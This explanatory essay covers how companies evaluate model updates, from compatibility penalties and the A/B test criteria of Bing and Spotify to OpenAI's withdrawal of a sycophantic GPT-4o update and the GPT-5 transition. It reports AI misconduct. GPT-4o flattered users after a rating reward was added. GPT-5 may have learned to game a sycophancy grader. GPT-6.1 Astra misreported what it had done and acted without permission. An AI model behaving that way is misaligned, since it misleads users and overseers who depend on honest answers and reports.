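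Giving extra weight to images that the incumbent classified correctly looks better still, since it improves every column. Bansal and colleagues had proposed the same kind of penalty and found on three datasets that it made updates more compatible while keeping accuracy high. But it is not dependable. When Yan and colleagues retrained one architecture on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the extra weight raised the error rate from 41.06% to 45.47% and new errors from 7.77% to 11.07%. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, because different people rely on different parts of a model.

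An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, here 16, so that the differences between them partly cancel out. It had the fewest new errors in the table, but it needs 16 times the computation for every image, and the incumbent has to be an ensemble too. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that need less computation on models that learn additional categories. Ordinary training gave new errors on 9.15% of ImageNet images from the original categories. Distilling an ensemble into a single network reduced this to 7.61%, and the paper's own method reduced it to 6.09% with almost the same overall error rate. That method uses both the incumbent and a separately trained new model, so a team has to train two networks to deploy one.

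Other researchers have averaged the weights of the old and new models, which works only if the two have the same architecture.

For language models, Echterhoff and colleagues train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a general model to one task. They start with the new model's adapter and continue training it. For each word fragment, they move the adapted model's predictions closer to the new model's if it predicted the fragment correctly, and closer to the old model's if it didn't. After training, the company only has to run one model.

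In the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, this reduced new errors on HellaSwag from 10.27% to 6.10%. It also raised accuracy to 79.53%, which alone would have reduced new errors to about 7.8% if the two models' errors had overlapped only as much as before. By that estimate, about 60% of the improvement came from higher accuracy and 40% from closer agreement with Llama 1.

A company can also keep both models and send the riskiest requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. On one set of programming problems, after the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, the method repaired 29% of the new errors and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. On school maths with Qwen 2.5, it repaired 27% but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, because the old model also reintroduced some of its own errors. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals used to pick risky requests after seeing the results, so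 a company that had to choose them in advance would probably do worse.

### Keeping old mistakes

Requiring compatibility can also preserve the incumbent's mistakes. This was partly how the method worked in Yan and colleagues' tests. New errors fell from 6.44% to 5.25% when they retrained ResNet-18 to imitate the incumbent only on images the incumbent had classified correctly, and to 2.35% when it imitated the incumbent on all images, with extra weight on the correct ones. They explain that the candidate has to learn the incumbent's behaviour from all the images, including those the incumbent gets wrong.

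If the old model is poor, little of its behavior is worth preserving. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved 3.41% of the GSM8K problems, and Phi 1.5 solved 30.02%. Compatibility training for this update lowered the new model's score to 26.99% and reduced new errors only from 2.01% to 1.97%. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that their method could pass on the old model's biases, which they did not test. The method worked best when the two models were about equally accurate, in which case an update has little benefit beyond the errors it corrects.

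If the candidate cannot answer a question correctly, Echterhoff and colleagues would rather it repeated the incumbent's wrong answer, because users may already have learned how to deal with that answer.

### When a new error is worse than an old one

In Bansal and colleagues' game, a new error on a trusted object at first leaves the worker five points worse off, because they lose four points instead of earning one. Once the worker has learned to avoid the error, they only miss out on the one point. New errors should therefore be weighted heavily just after an update and less as people adjust. The weight should stay high for software that nobody revises, and for people whose model changes again before they have learned its pattern of errors.

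A new error also does more harm where people had stopped checking. In the credit-risk experiment, Srivastava and colleagues found that most flips were on cases where the models had low confidence, but some were on cases where the incumbent had been highly confident. A user is most likely to accept an answer unchecked when the model's confidence is high. When little is at stake, or the affected cases rarely occur in practice, Srivastava and colleagues accept that a team may prefer the more accurate model despite its new errors.

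The same update can suit one user and harm another. According to Srivastava and colleagues' figures, a retrained text-recognition model corrected nearly three errors for every new one it made across all characters, which would suit someone digitising old letters. But a finance department depends on the digit zero, and the retrained model misread at least 79 of every 100 zeros that the old model had read correctly.

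## Bing's search experiments and the case for one well-built criterion

An update that raises accuracy can still fail a finance department that depends on one digit, but accuracy may have been the wrong metric for that department. Researchers at Microsoft drew a similar lesson from an experiment on Bing, the company's search engine. They still wanted to judge updates by a single criterion, so they looked for a better one.

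The experiment was an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the incumbent or the candidate and compares their behaviour. A bug gave one group very poor search results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

Bing's executives had set two long-term goals, query share (Bing's portion of all web searches) and revenue per search, and the bug seemed to advance both. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better than the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more at first, but gradually loses customers to competitors.

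### From query share to sessions per user

Bing can count its own queries but not the whole market's, so the team looked at what determines its own monthly total:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The total number of queries is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment cannot show how a change affects the number of users, because the experimenters decide how many go into each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a drop may mean that people found their answers sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often.

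Suppose an update makes people return 2% less often but forces them to make 12.5% more queries per session. Queries per user rise by about 10% (0.98 × 1.125 ≈ 1.10), although the update has made the search engine worse. Sessions per user would reveal the problem by falling 2%. However, Kohavi and colleagues do not report how sessions per user changed in the experiment with the bug, so we know that the other two metrics failed there but not whether this one would have worked.

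Sessions per user became a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC). An OEC is the metric, or weighted combination of metrics, that a company chooses in advance to decide whether a change goes ahead. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing.

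Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, describe a case where such a criterion improved an update. Bing tested advertisements with extra links to pages on the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per search, and the feature then earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no overall harm to users.

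### The case for deciding on one number

Kohavi and Longbotham recommend calculating hundreds of metrics to understand an experiment but using only the overall evaluation criterion (OEC) to make the decision. If a team tracks 200 metrics and calls a change significant when chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time, about ten will show a significant change even if the update does nothing. A team that can choose its deciding metric afterwards will usually find one that favors the update.

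Teams can be tempted to choose a favourable metric even when the results aren't due to chance. Dmitriev and Wu (2016) explain in *Measuring Metrics* that Bing teams were tempted to declare success when people clicked more on their own feature, although most of those clicks usually came at the expense of other parts of the page. In the mortgage dispute, only one side would have had a favourable figure if both had agreed beforehand on a single measure, either the Gini coefficient or defaults in the riskiest tenth.

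Fixing the trade-offs in advance also stops teams from undoing each other's work. Suppose one team approves an update that earns $1 million and loses a million sessions, which makes sense only if a session is worth no more than $1. Another approves an update that costs $2 million and gains a million sessions, which makes sense only if a session is worth at least $2. Together, the updates cost the company $1 million and leave the number of sessions unchanged. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but if both teams had used the same dollar value for a session, they would have rejected at least one of the updates.

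There is also a theoretical argument. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a decision-maker whose preferences between uncertain prospects meet four conditions acts as if maximising the average value of a single number, called expected utility:

1. The decision-maker can compare any two prospects.
2. The preferences do not run in a circle.
3. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs every possible gain, or so good that the tiniest chance of it justifies any loss.
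4. Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to both prospects does not reverse the preference between them.

Suppose an update has a 90% chance of a benefit of 10 units and a 10% chance of a harm of 50 units. Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the company should approve it. If the harm were 100 units, the expected utility would be −1 and the company should reject it.

The theorem strongly supports having one criterion, but not any particular metric. It proves that a consistent decision-maker's preferences can be written as one number, which need not be AUC, accuracy or sessions per user. The number also need not be a simple average, and can include a heavy penalty for harm to a small group. Someone who rejects an update despite its higher AUC may therefore be acting consistently on a utility that AUC does not measure.

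### Net benefit

Medicine already has a criterion built in this way, net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of true positives (flagged people who have the event), and FP is the number of false positives (flagged people who do not). The number of people assessed is n, and t is the risk threshold for treatment.

The weight t/(1 − t) comes from the threshold t. At a risk of t, treating and not treating should be equally good, so t times the benefit of treating someone who needs it must equal 1 − t times the harm of treating someone who doesn't. The harm is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit. With a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that with a threshold of 5%, leaving the disease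 untreated counts as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people will have a heart attack, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. The current model is well calibrated. The updated model ranks everyone in the same order but underestimates their risk, so fewer people reach the threshold for treatment.

| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 300 | 120 |
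| True positives | 80 | 45 |
| False positives | 220 | 75 |
| Net benefit | 0.056 | 0.037 |

The calculation is 0.080 − 0.220 × 1/9 = 0.056 for the incumbent and 0.045 − 0.075 × 1/9 = 0.037 for the candidate. The difference is equivalent to missing 19 more heart attacks per 1,000 people with no reduction in unnecessary treatment. The two models have the same AUC because the ranking has not changed.

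The candidate spares 145 people an unnecessary treatment. Each counts as one ninth of a true positive, so together they equal about 16 true positives. But the candidate misses 35 heart attacks that the incumbent would have caught. Of the 180 people it no longer flags, 19% have heart attacks, nearly double the threshold, so by the doctors' standard the whole group should be treated.

Unlike accuracy, net benefit is a proper measure, so reporting false risks cannot improve a model's expected net benefit. But net benefit at a single threshold reflects only errors that move people across that threshold. If a model reports a 30% risk for someone whose true risk is 60%, a doctor who treats patients above a 10% risk will treat that person anyway. Another doctor who uses the same model to decide on surgery at a 40% threshold would wrongly decide against operating.

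### Who sets the weights

Net benefit makes the weighting explicit, but someone still has to choose it. A patient who considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure should have the procedure at a risk of 20%, according to *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*. A patient who fears cancer more should have the procedure at a lower risk. Researchers therefore often plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of risk thresholds. People with different priorities can agree on a model that is better across the whole range, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on whose priorities are used.

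Bing's executives had chosen goals that could reward bad results, so Bing needed a way to check its metrics. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of more than 100 past experiments that staff had labelled as good or bad for users. To avoid favouring the existing metrics, a panel reviewed each experiment with its owner and also considered user studies and feedback. The researchers then counted how often a statistically significant change in each metric agreed with the label.

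The results support the team's original diagnosis. More queries per user and more clicks on advertisements usually accompanied changes that were bad for users. But sessions per user had the lowest agreement of the metrics compared, because it rarely moved. To raise it, a change usually has to win searches away from another search engine, and few people change their habits that much during a short experiment.

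Running the experiment longer does not solve this problem. More users join over time, which would normally make an estimate more precise, but the number of sessions also varies more from user to user. Kohavi and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancelled out over 31 days. A company that wants to detect a smaller change in sessions per user needs more users each day.

The alternative is to use a proxy, a measure that responds sooner and predicts the long-term goal, but choosing one takes care. Dmitriev and Wu compared the time until a user clicks on any result with the time until a user clicks on one and stays away from Bing for at least 30 seconds. The second measure agreed with the labels three times as often.

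*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) shows that the right weight for a proxy depends on the size of the experiment. If the experiment were infinitely large, a company should consider only its main long-term metric, but in a smaller experiment it should also give weight to proxies. The weights in a good criterion may therefore vary from test to test, although a company can set the formula for them beforehand.

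Past experiments can also show whether a decision rule works. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), which draws on Netflix's thousands of tests a year, proposes estimating the total gain in the main metric if a company had applied a given rule to every past experiment. It argues that launching whenever a result is statistically significant generally does not maximize this gain. The method is a good way to choose between rules once a company knows its goal, but it does not determine whether Netflix should value revenue or how long customers stay. Bing's comparison likewise depended on the panel's judgement of what was good for users.

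### What goes unmeasured

A criterion can include only harms that someone records. A simple measure of success for a search engine is whether the user clicks on a result and stays there for more than 30 seconds. If an update displays the time in Rome at the top of the page, people who wanted to know it no longer need to click, so the measure counts their searches as failures.

Recording errors can also make a metric misleading. In another Bing experiment, extra code slowed the page slightly after each click, and recorded clicks went up. Kohavi and colleagues found that people were not clicking more. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of those messages time to arrive.

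Some harm also continues after the measurement stops. A bug gave one group of Bing users a very bad experience, and three months later their behaviour had still not fully returned to its earlier level. A two-week experiment would have recorded only part of the damage. A harmful update can even do well in a short test, as one version of GPT-4o did in OpenAI's A/B test. The company soon withdrew that version because it flattered users.

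A list of a hundred metrics can fail in these ways too, since it also omits whatever nobody thought to record. But a longer list gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong. In one experiment on Microsoft's MSN home page, designers moved a group of links higher up, and the share of displays that led to a click fell by 40%. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Dirty Dozen* that the rate fell because clicks rose by 74% while the number of times the links were displayed rose by 200%. Revenue increased and the update was a success, but anyone who saw only the click rate would have rejected it.

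### Gains to some and losses to others

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about one decision-maker, but an update affects many people. Bing averages its metrics over all users, so extra sessions from some can offset lost sessions from others. Its OEC also weighs Microsoft's revenue against slower pages for users.

Net benefit averages over people in the same way. If the candidate in the heart attack example underestimated risk for only a tenth of patients, overall net benefit would fall by about 0.002, and a small improvement for everyone else would hide the loss.

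A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 supports such offsetting in theory. If a group and all its members meet the four conditions, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A large enough gain for some people can then outweigh a loss to others. But the theorem does not provide the weights or a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

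Another economist, Peter Diamond, objected in 1967 that a group should not have to meet the fourth condition. If two equally ill patients need the only dose of a drug, giving it to the first patient and tossing a coin get the same score from a sum that weights the patients equally. Many people think the coin is fairer. An update whose errors always fall on the same group raises a similar concern, even when the total improves.

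A company that shares this concern can still use a single criterion that gives that group extra weight or sets a fixed limit on the group's losses, though checking each group separately takes far more data. The site-link experiment already had a limit of this kind, since its criterion was to raise revenue without worsening key measures of user engagement.

### Spotify's guardrails

Spotify, the music streaming company, has turned such limits into a general rule. Its researchers, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, object that a good OEC takes long research and wide agreement within a company. They add that a large company may be too diverse for one measure, and that employees can find a complicated formula hard to interpret. Spotify's rule instead gives each metric a role and recommends releasing a change only if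 it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric, which the change aims to improve, shows a significant improvement.
2. Every guardrail metric passes a test showing that it has not worsened by more than a set margin.
3. No metric shows a significant deterioration.
4. No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself.

For a change meant to increase music listening, the success metric could be minutes of music played. Minutes of podcasts played would be a guardrail, to catch listening that merely shifts from podcasts to music. The share of users whose app crashes would be a deterioration metric. A quality test would check whether the two groups are the intended sizes, since a mismatch suggests the comparison is unfair.

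The margin for a guardrail is a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the company will accept as "no worse". Suppose the margin for podcast listening is 1% and the experiment shows a fall of 0.2%. If the true fall could plausibly be as large as 0.7%, the guardrail passes, but if it could be as large as 1.3%, the guardrail fails, even though the experiment has not shown any harm.

A deterioration test reverses the burden of proof by blocking a change only when there is clear evidence of harm. Spotify applies it to the success and guardrail metrics as well. If a large experiment shows podcast listening has fallen by 0.3% to 0.7%, the change passes the guardrail but fails the deterioration test. Schultzberg and colleagues include this second check partly because experimenters may choose margins that are too wide.

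Spotify fixes this rule in advance, and it produces one recommendation, as an OEC does. The main difference is that no gain in music listening can make up for a failed guardrail. That protects podcast listeners, but the rule can also reject a change with a huge benefit and a loss just over the margin while accepting one with a tiny benefit and a loss just under it. An OEC would compare the sizes of the gains and losses.

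### Why guardrails need more power

Statisticians usually demand stronger evidence from each test when they run several, because each test is another chance of a false positive. This stricter standard is right for Spotify's success metrics because improving a single one is enough. With five independent success metrics and a 5% false-positive rate for each, a change with no effect has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). Testing each at 1% reduces that chance to about 5%.

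Adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter false-positive rate, because a change must pass all of them. If a change really reduces podcast listening by the full margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail by mistake, and more guardrails can only lower its chance of approval.

Good changes may fail when they have to pass several guardrails. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect, or here, that a harmless change passes a guardrail. Experimenters often aim for 80%. At that level, a harmless change has only a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing five independent guardrails, and an 11% chance of passing ten.

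To keep the overall chance at 80% or more, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of a missed improvement among the tests. If that risk is β and there are G guardrails, each guardrail, and the test for success, needs a power of

1 − β/(G + 1).

With β at 20% and five guardrails, this is about 96.7%. The full rule needs a small further adjustment for false alarms from the deterioration and quality tests. In simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the rule approved a beneficial change only 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them.

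This protection requires more users. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate, raising power from 80% to 96.7% takes about twice as many users, and a test with ten guardrails would need about 2.3 times as many. If the guardrails are correlated, the correction adds more users than necessary. In simulations with very highly correlated metrics, the rule approved 95% of beneficial changes instead of the intended 80%.

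Teams can reduce the required sample by widening the margins, but they would then accept larger losses. Doubling a margin cuts the number of users needed to about a quarter. Teams can also test only for deterioration, which does not increase the required sample, as Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* explains. But a small experiment will rarely find clear evidence of harm even when the harm is real, so passing that test is little evidence that the update is safe.

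Even with hundreds of millions of users, Spotify finds it hard to test every idea precisely. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports that more than 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the app's mobile home screen in one year. The company counts an experiment with no clear effect as informative only if it had enough data on every metric. In the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, about 64% of experiments are informative, and only about 12% find an improvement worth releasing.

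## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Spotify's guardrails can protect only what a team has thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed many checks, none of which measured flattery. Four days after the release began, the company started to withdraw the update because the new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

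The fullest accounts of the update are OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The investigation is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### The checks before launch

The update was to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI checked each candidate in four ways:

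- Offline evaluations ran it on stored test sets covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to it and judged how it came across.
- Safety evaluations tested mostly whether malicious users could get dangerous help from it, and also how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.
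- Small A/B tests gave it to some users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two responses shown side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT.

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH then did best in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back the next day.

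### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting behaviour depends on each signal's weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and added more recent data.

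OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business idea. The main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64 and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, so training still rewards the frank answer more.

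Now suppose that a better memory makes the flattery more personal and raises its rating from 0.8 to 1.0. The flattering answer's total becomes 0.65, and training favours flattery. The memory change would have done nothing without the ratings signal, and the ratings signal did no harm without the memory change. Testing each one separately would have missed the problem. (OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.)

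The ratings also counted in the A/B test. OpenAI had trained the candidate to earn approval and then measured whether users approved of it, so a good result was likely whether or not its answers had become more useful. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that an A/B test on its own can do little to shape a model, because it yields only one bit of information per proposed update. A training reward shapes the model much more, since it acts on every response the model produces in training.

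### The decision

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release the update, the offline evaluations generally looked good and the A/B tests were favourable, but some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

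The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If they are right, the managers had a specific complaint to weigh against the good numbers, not just a vague feeling. The complaint was about behaviour that the company's rules already discouraged, and the managers could have tested for it before the launch.

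OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison agreed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

OpenAI had many metrics, so relying on one number did not cause this failure. But ratings, side-by-side choices and return visits can all improve when users enjoy being flattered. Three independent tests that each miss a harmful change half the time will all miss it only one time in eight. When all three reward flattery, however, a flattering model passes every one, and the second and third tests add almost nothing to the first. The offline and safety evaluations measured other things, but not sycophancy. A single criterion that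 heavily penalized sycophancy would have done better than all of them.

The result for return visits is the most surprising, because they would have been a reasonable measure for ChatGPT. Bing's researchers had moved to a similar measure because satisfied people come back. However, flattery may be why people return to a chatbot, whereas they return to a search engine mostly because it finds what they're looking for.

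Rare, serious harm is also very hard to detect from averages in a small test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after August 2025 OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven such people, too few to change the average ratings noticeably.

### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". The company published no new benchmark scores because the improvements were hard to quantify, according to Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025).

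Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Such a change is quick but has less effect than retraining. On Monday 28 April the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the earlier version back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to follow that day.

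The speed of the withdrawal is the best argument in OpenAI's defence. No set of tests will catch everything, and some changes in tone become obvious only when millions of people use a model. A company that can reverse an update in a day can reasonably accept more risk than one that can't. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

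But the rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to its late March update, known internally as GG. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI knowingly left this milder form of the fault in its default model because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding.

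GG had also been in use for about four weeks by then, and OpenAI had not withdrawn it. Monitoring works well for sudden, absurd faults, but less well for faults that users enjoy. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases do not establish how much the chatbot contributed, and most probably had little to do with HH, which was available for only a few days. But they suggest that the serious risk lay in months of milder sycophancy, which the rollback did not end.

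### Impressions as a reason to block a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence came from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and A/B tests looked good.

A veto of this kind can be arbitrary. OpenAI has said that its testers were right about HH, but it has not said how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 30% of the other 95. A veto would then stop 4 bad updates and about 28 good ones, which is worth doing only if the harm from a bad update is at least seven times the benefit of a good one.

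The trade-off changes if testers' unease leads to a test rather than a veto. Testers who thought HH was too eager to please could have written down examples, and OpenAI could have compared how often HH and the incumbent gave undeserved praise on the same requests. A false alarm would then briefly delay a good update instead of blocking it. Other people can also check the result, which answers much of the complaint about arbitrariness.

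OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a new test for sycophancy, on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

These tests have a weakness, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If similar graders produced the scores in training and testing, the model may have learned partly to score well with the grader, just as HH had learned to earn thumbs-up. The old incentives also remained. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

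The clearest evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks unaided. However, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to press ahead without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

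OpenAI therefore kept its promise to let bad behaviour outweigh better capabilities. But GPT-6.1 Astra had also done badly on alignment tests, which supported the researchers' concerns. It is harder for a company to act when the numbers look good and only the testers object, as happened with HH.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

A safer model can also make a worse impression. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) listed scores of 94.6% on a mathematics competition and 74.9% on real programming tasks. With web search on, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. In the announcement, OpenAI also described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction.

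Many users were furious. They found GPT-5 cold and complained that it had forgotten their rapport with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). A day after the launch, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). He later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. One user had built a creative business around the model and lost it without notice. Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Because the posts came from only 381 accounts, they are evidence of why some people objected but not of how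 many did.

Many posts were about losing the choice of model. In a larger set of about 57,000 classified posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found slightly more posts about OpenAI's conduct and trustworthiness than about people's experiences with GPT-4o. No test of GPT-5 could have measured this complaint, because it was about how OpenAI made the switch.

Users' descriptions of what had changed in the model were not necessarily accurate either. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with three OpenAI models, five times each, and had a language model score every response out of ten. These are the average scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5:

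| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Weighted total of six measures | 9.07 | 9.20 |

Empathy scores barely differed, although users had complained about a loss of empathy. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis and worse at holding back advice that is best left to professionals. Both of these differences were statistically significant, but they partly cancelled out in the weighted total, which did not change significantly.

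The study doesn't prove that users imagined the difference. Keeman and Keeman's automated scoring platform gave every model close to nine for empathy, so it may not have been sensitive to the warmth that users missed. GPT-5-mini was also not the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default.

OpenAI (2026) says the complaints led to improvements in personality and creative work in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and gives those improvements as one reason for retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The other reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That percentage understates its appeal, because it covers all users and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying ones.

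In August, most users lost GPT-4o as soon as GPT-5 arrived. OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice of the February retirement. When it announced in May 2026 that it would retire another model, o3, it gave 90 days' notice.

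## Leaderboard scores and changes between language model versions

When a provider retires a language model, companies that built products on it have to choose a replacement, and a public leaderboard is an obvious place to start. The best-known one, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), ranks models by users' votes. Others average scores on fixed tests. A high rank on either kind is evidence that a model is good in general, but a company needs to know whether it will do a particular job better than the company's current model.

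### From votes to a rating

A visitor to LMArena types a request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer, calls a tie or rejects both as bad, and only then learns the models' names. The platform's developers described the system in *Chatbot Arena* (2024).

Ranking models by their share of votes won would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, with the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, it becomes

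P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

Suppose model A wins 600 of 1,000 votes against model B. Its odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5) ≈ 70 points. If B beats a third model, C, by the same margin, A's predicted odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. A should then win about 69% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. With many models, a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely.

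Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged. A model with a 70-point lead is still expected to lose four votes in ten, and the rating doesn't show whether those losses are scattered across topics or include most of the questions about tax law.

With 1,000 votes, sampling error alone could put the gap anywhere from about 49 to 92 points. Leading models are often closer together than that, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing a very small share of the votes can reorder them.

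### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, over a weekend in April 2025. Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Its rating of 1417 put it above OpenAI's GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

However, the rating belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. Meta's announcement attributed it to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, a detail that was easy to miss. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first credited the released model with second place, then added a correction. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that other testers also noticed the mismatch and that Meta explained it had been experimenting.

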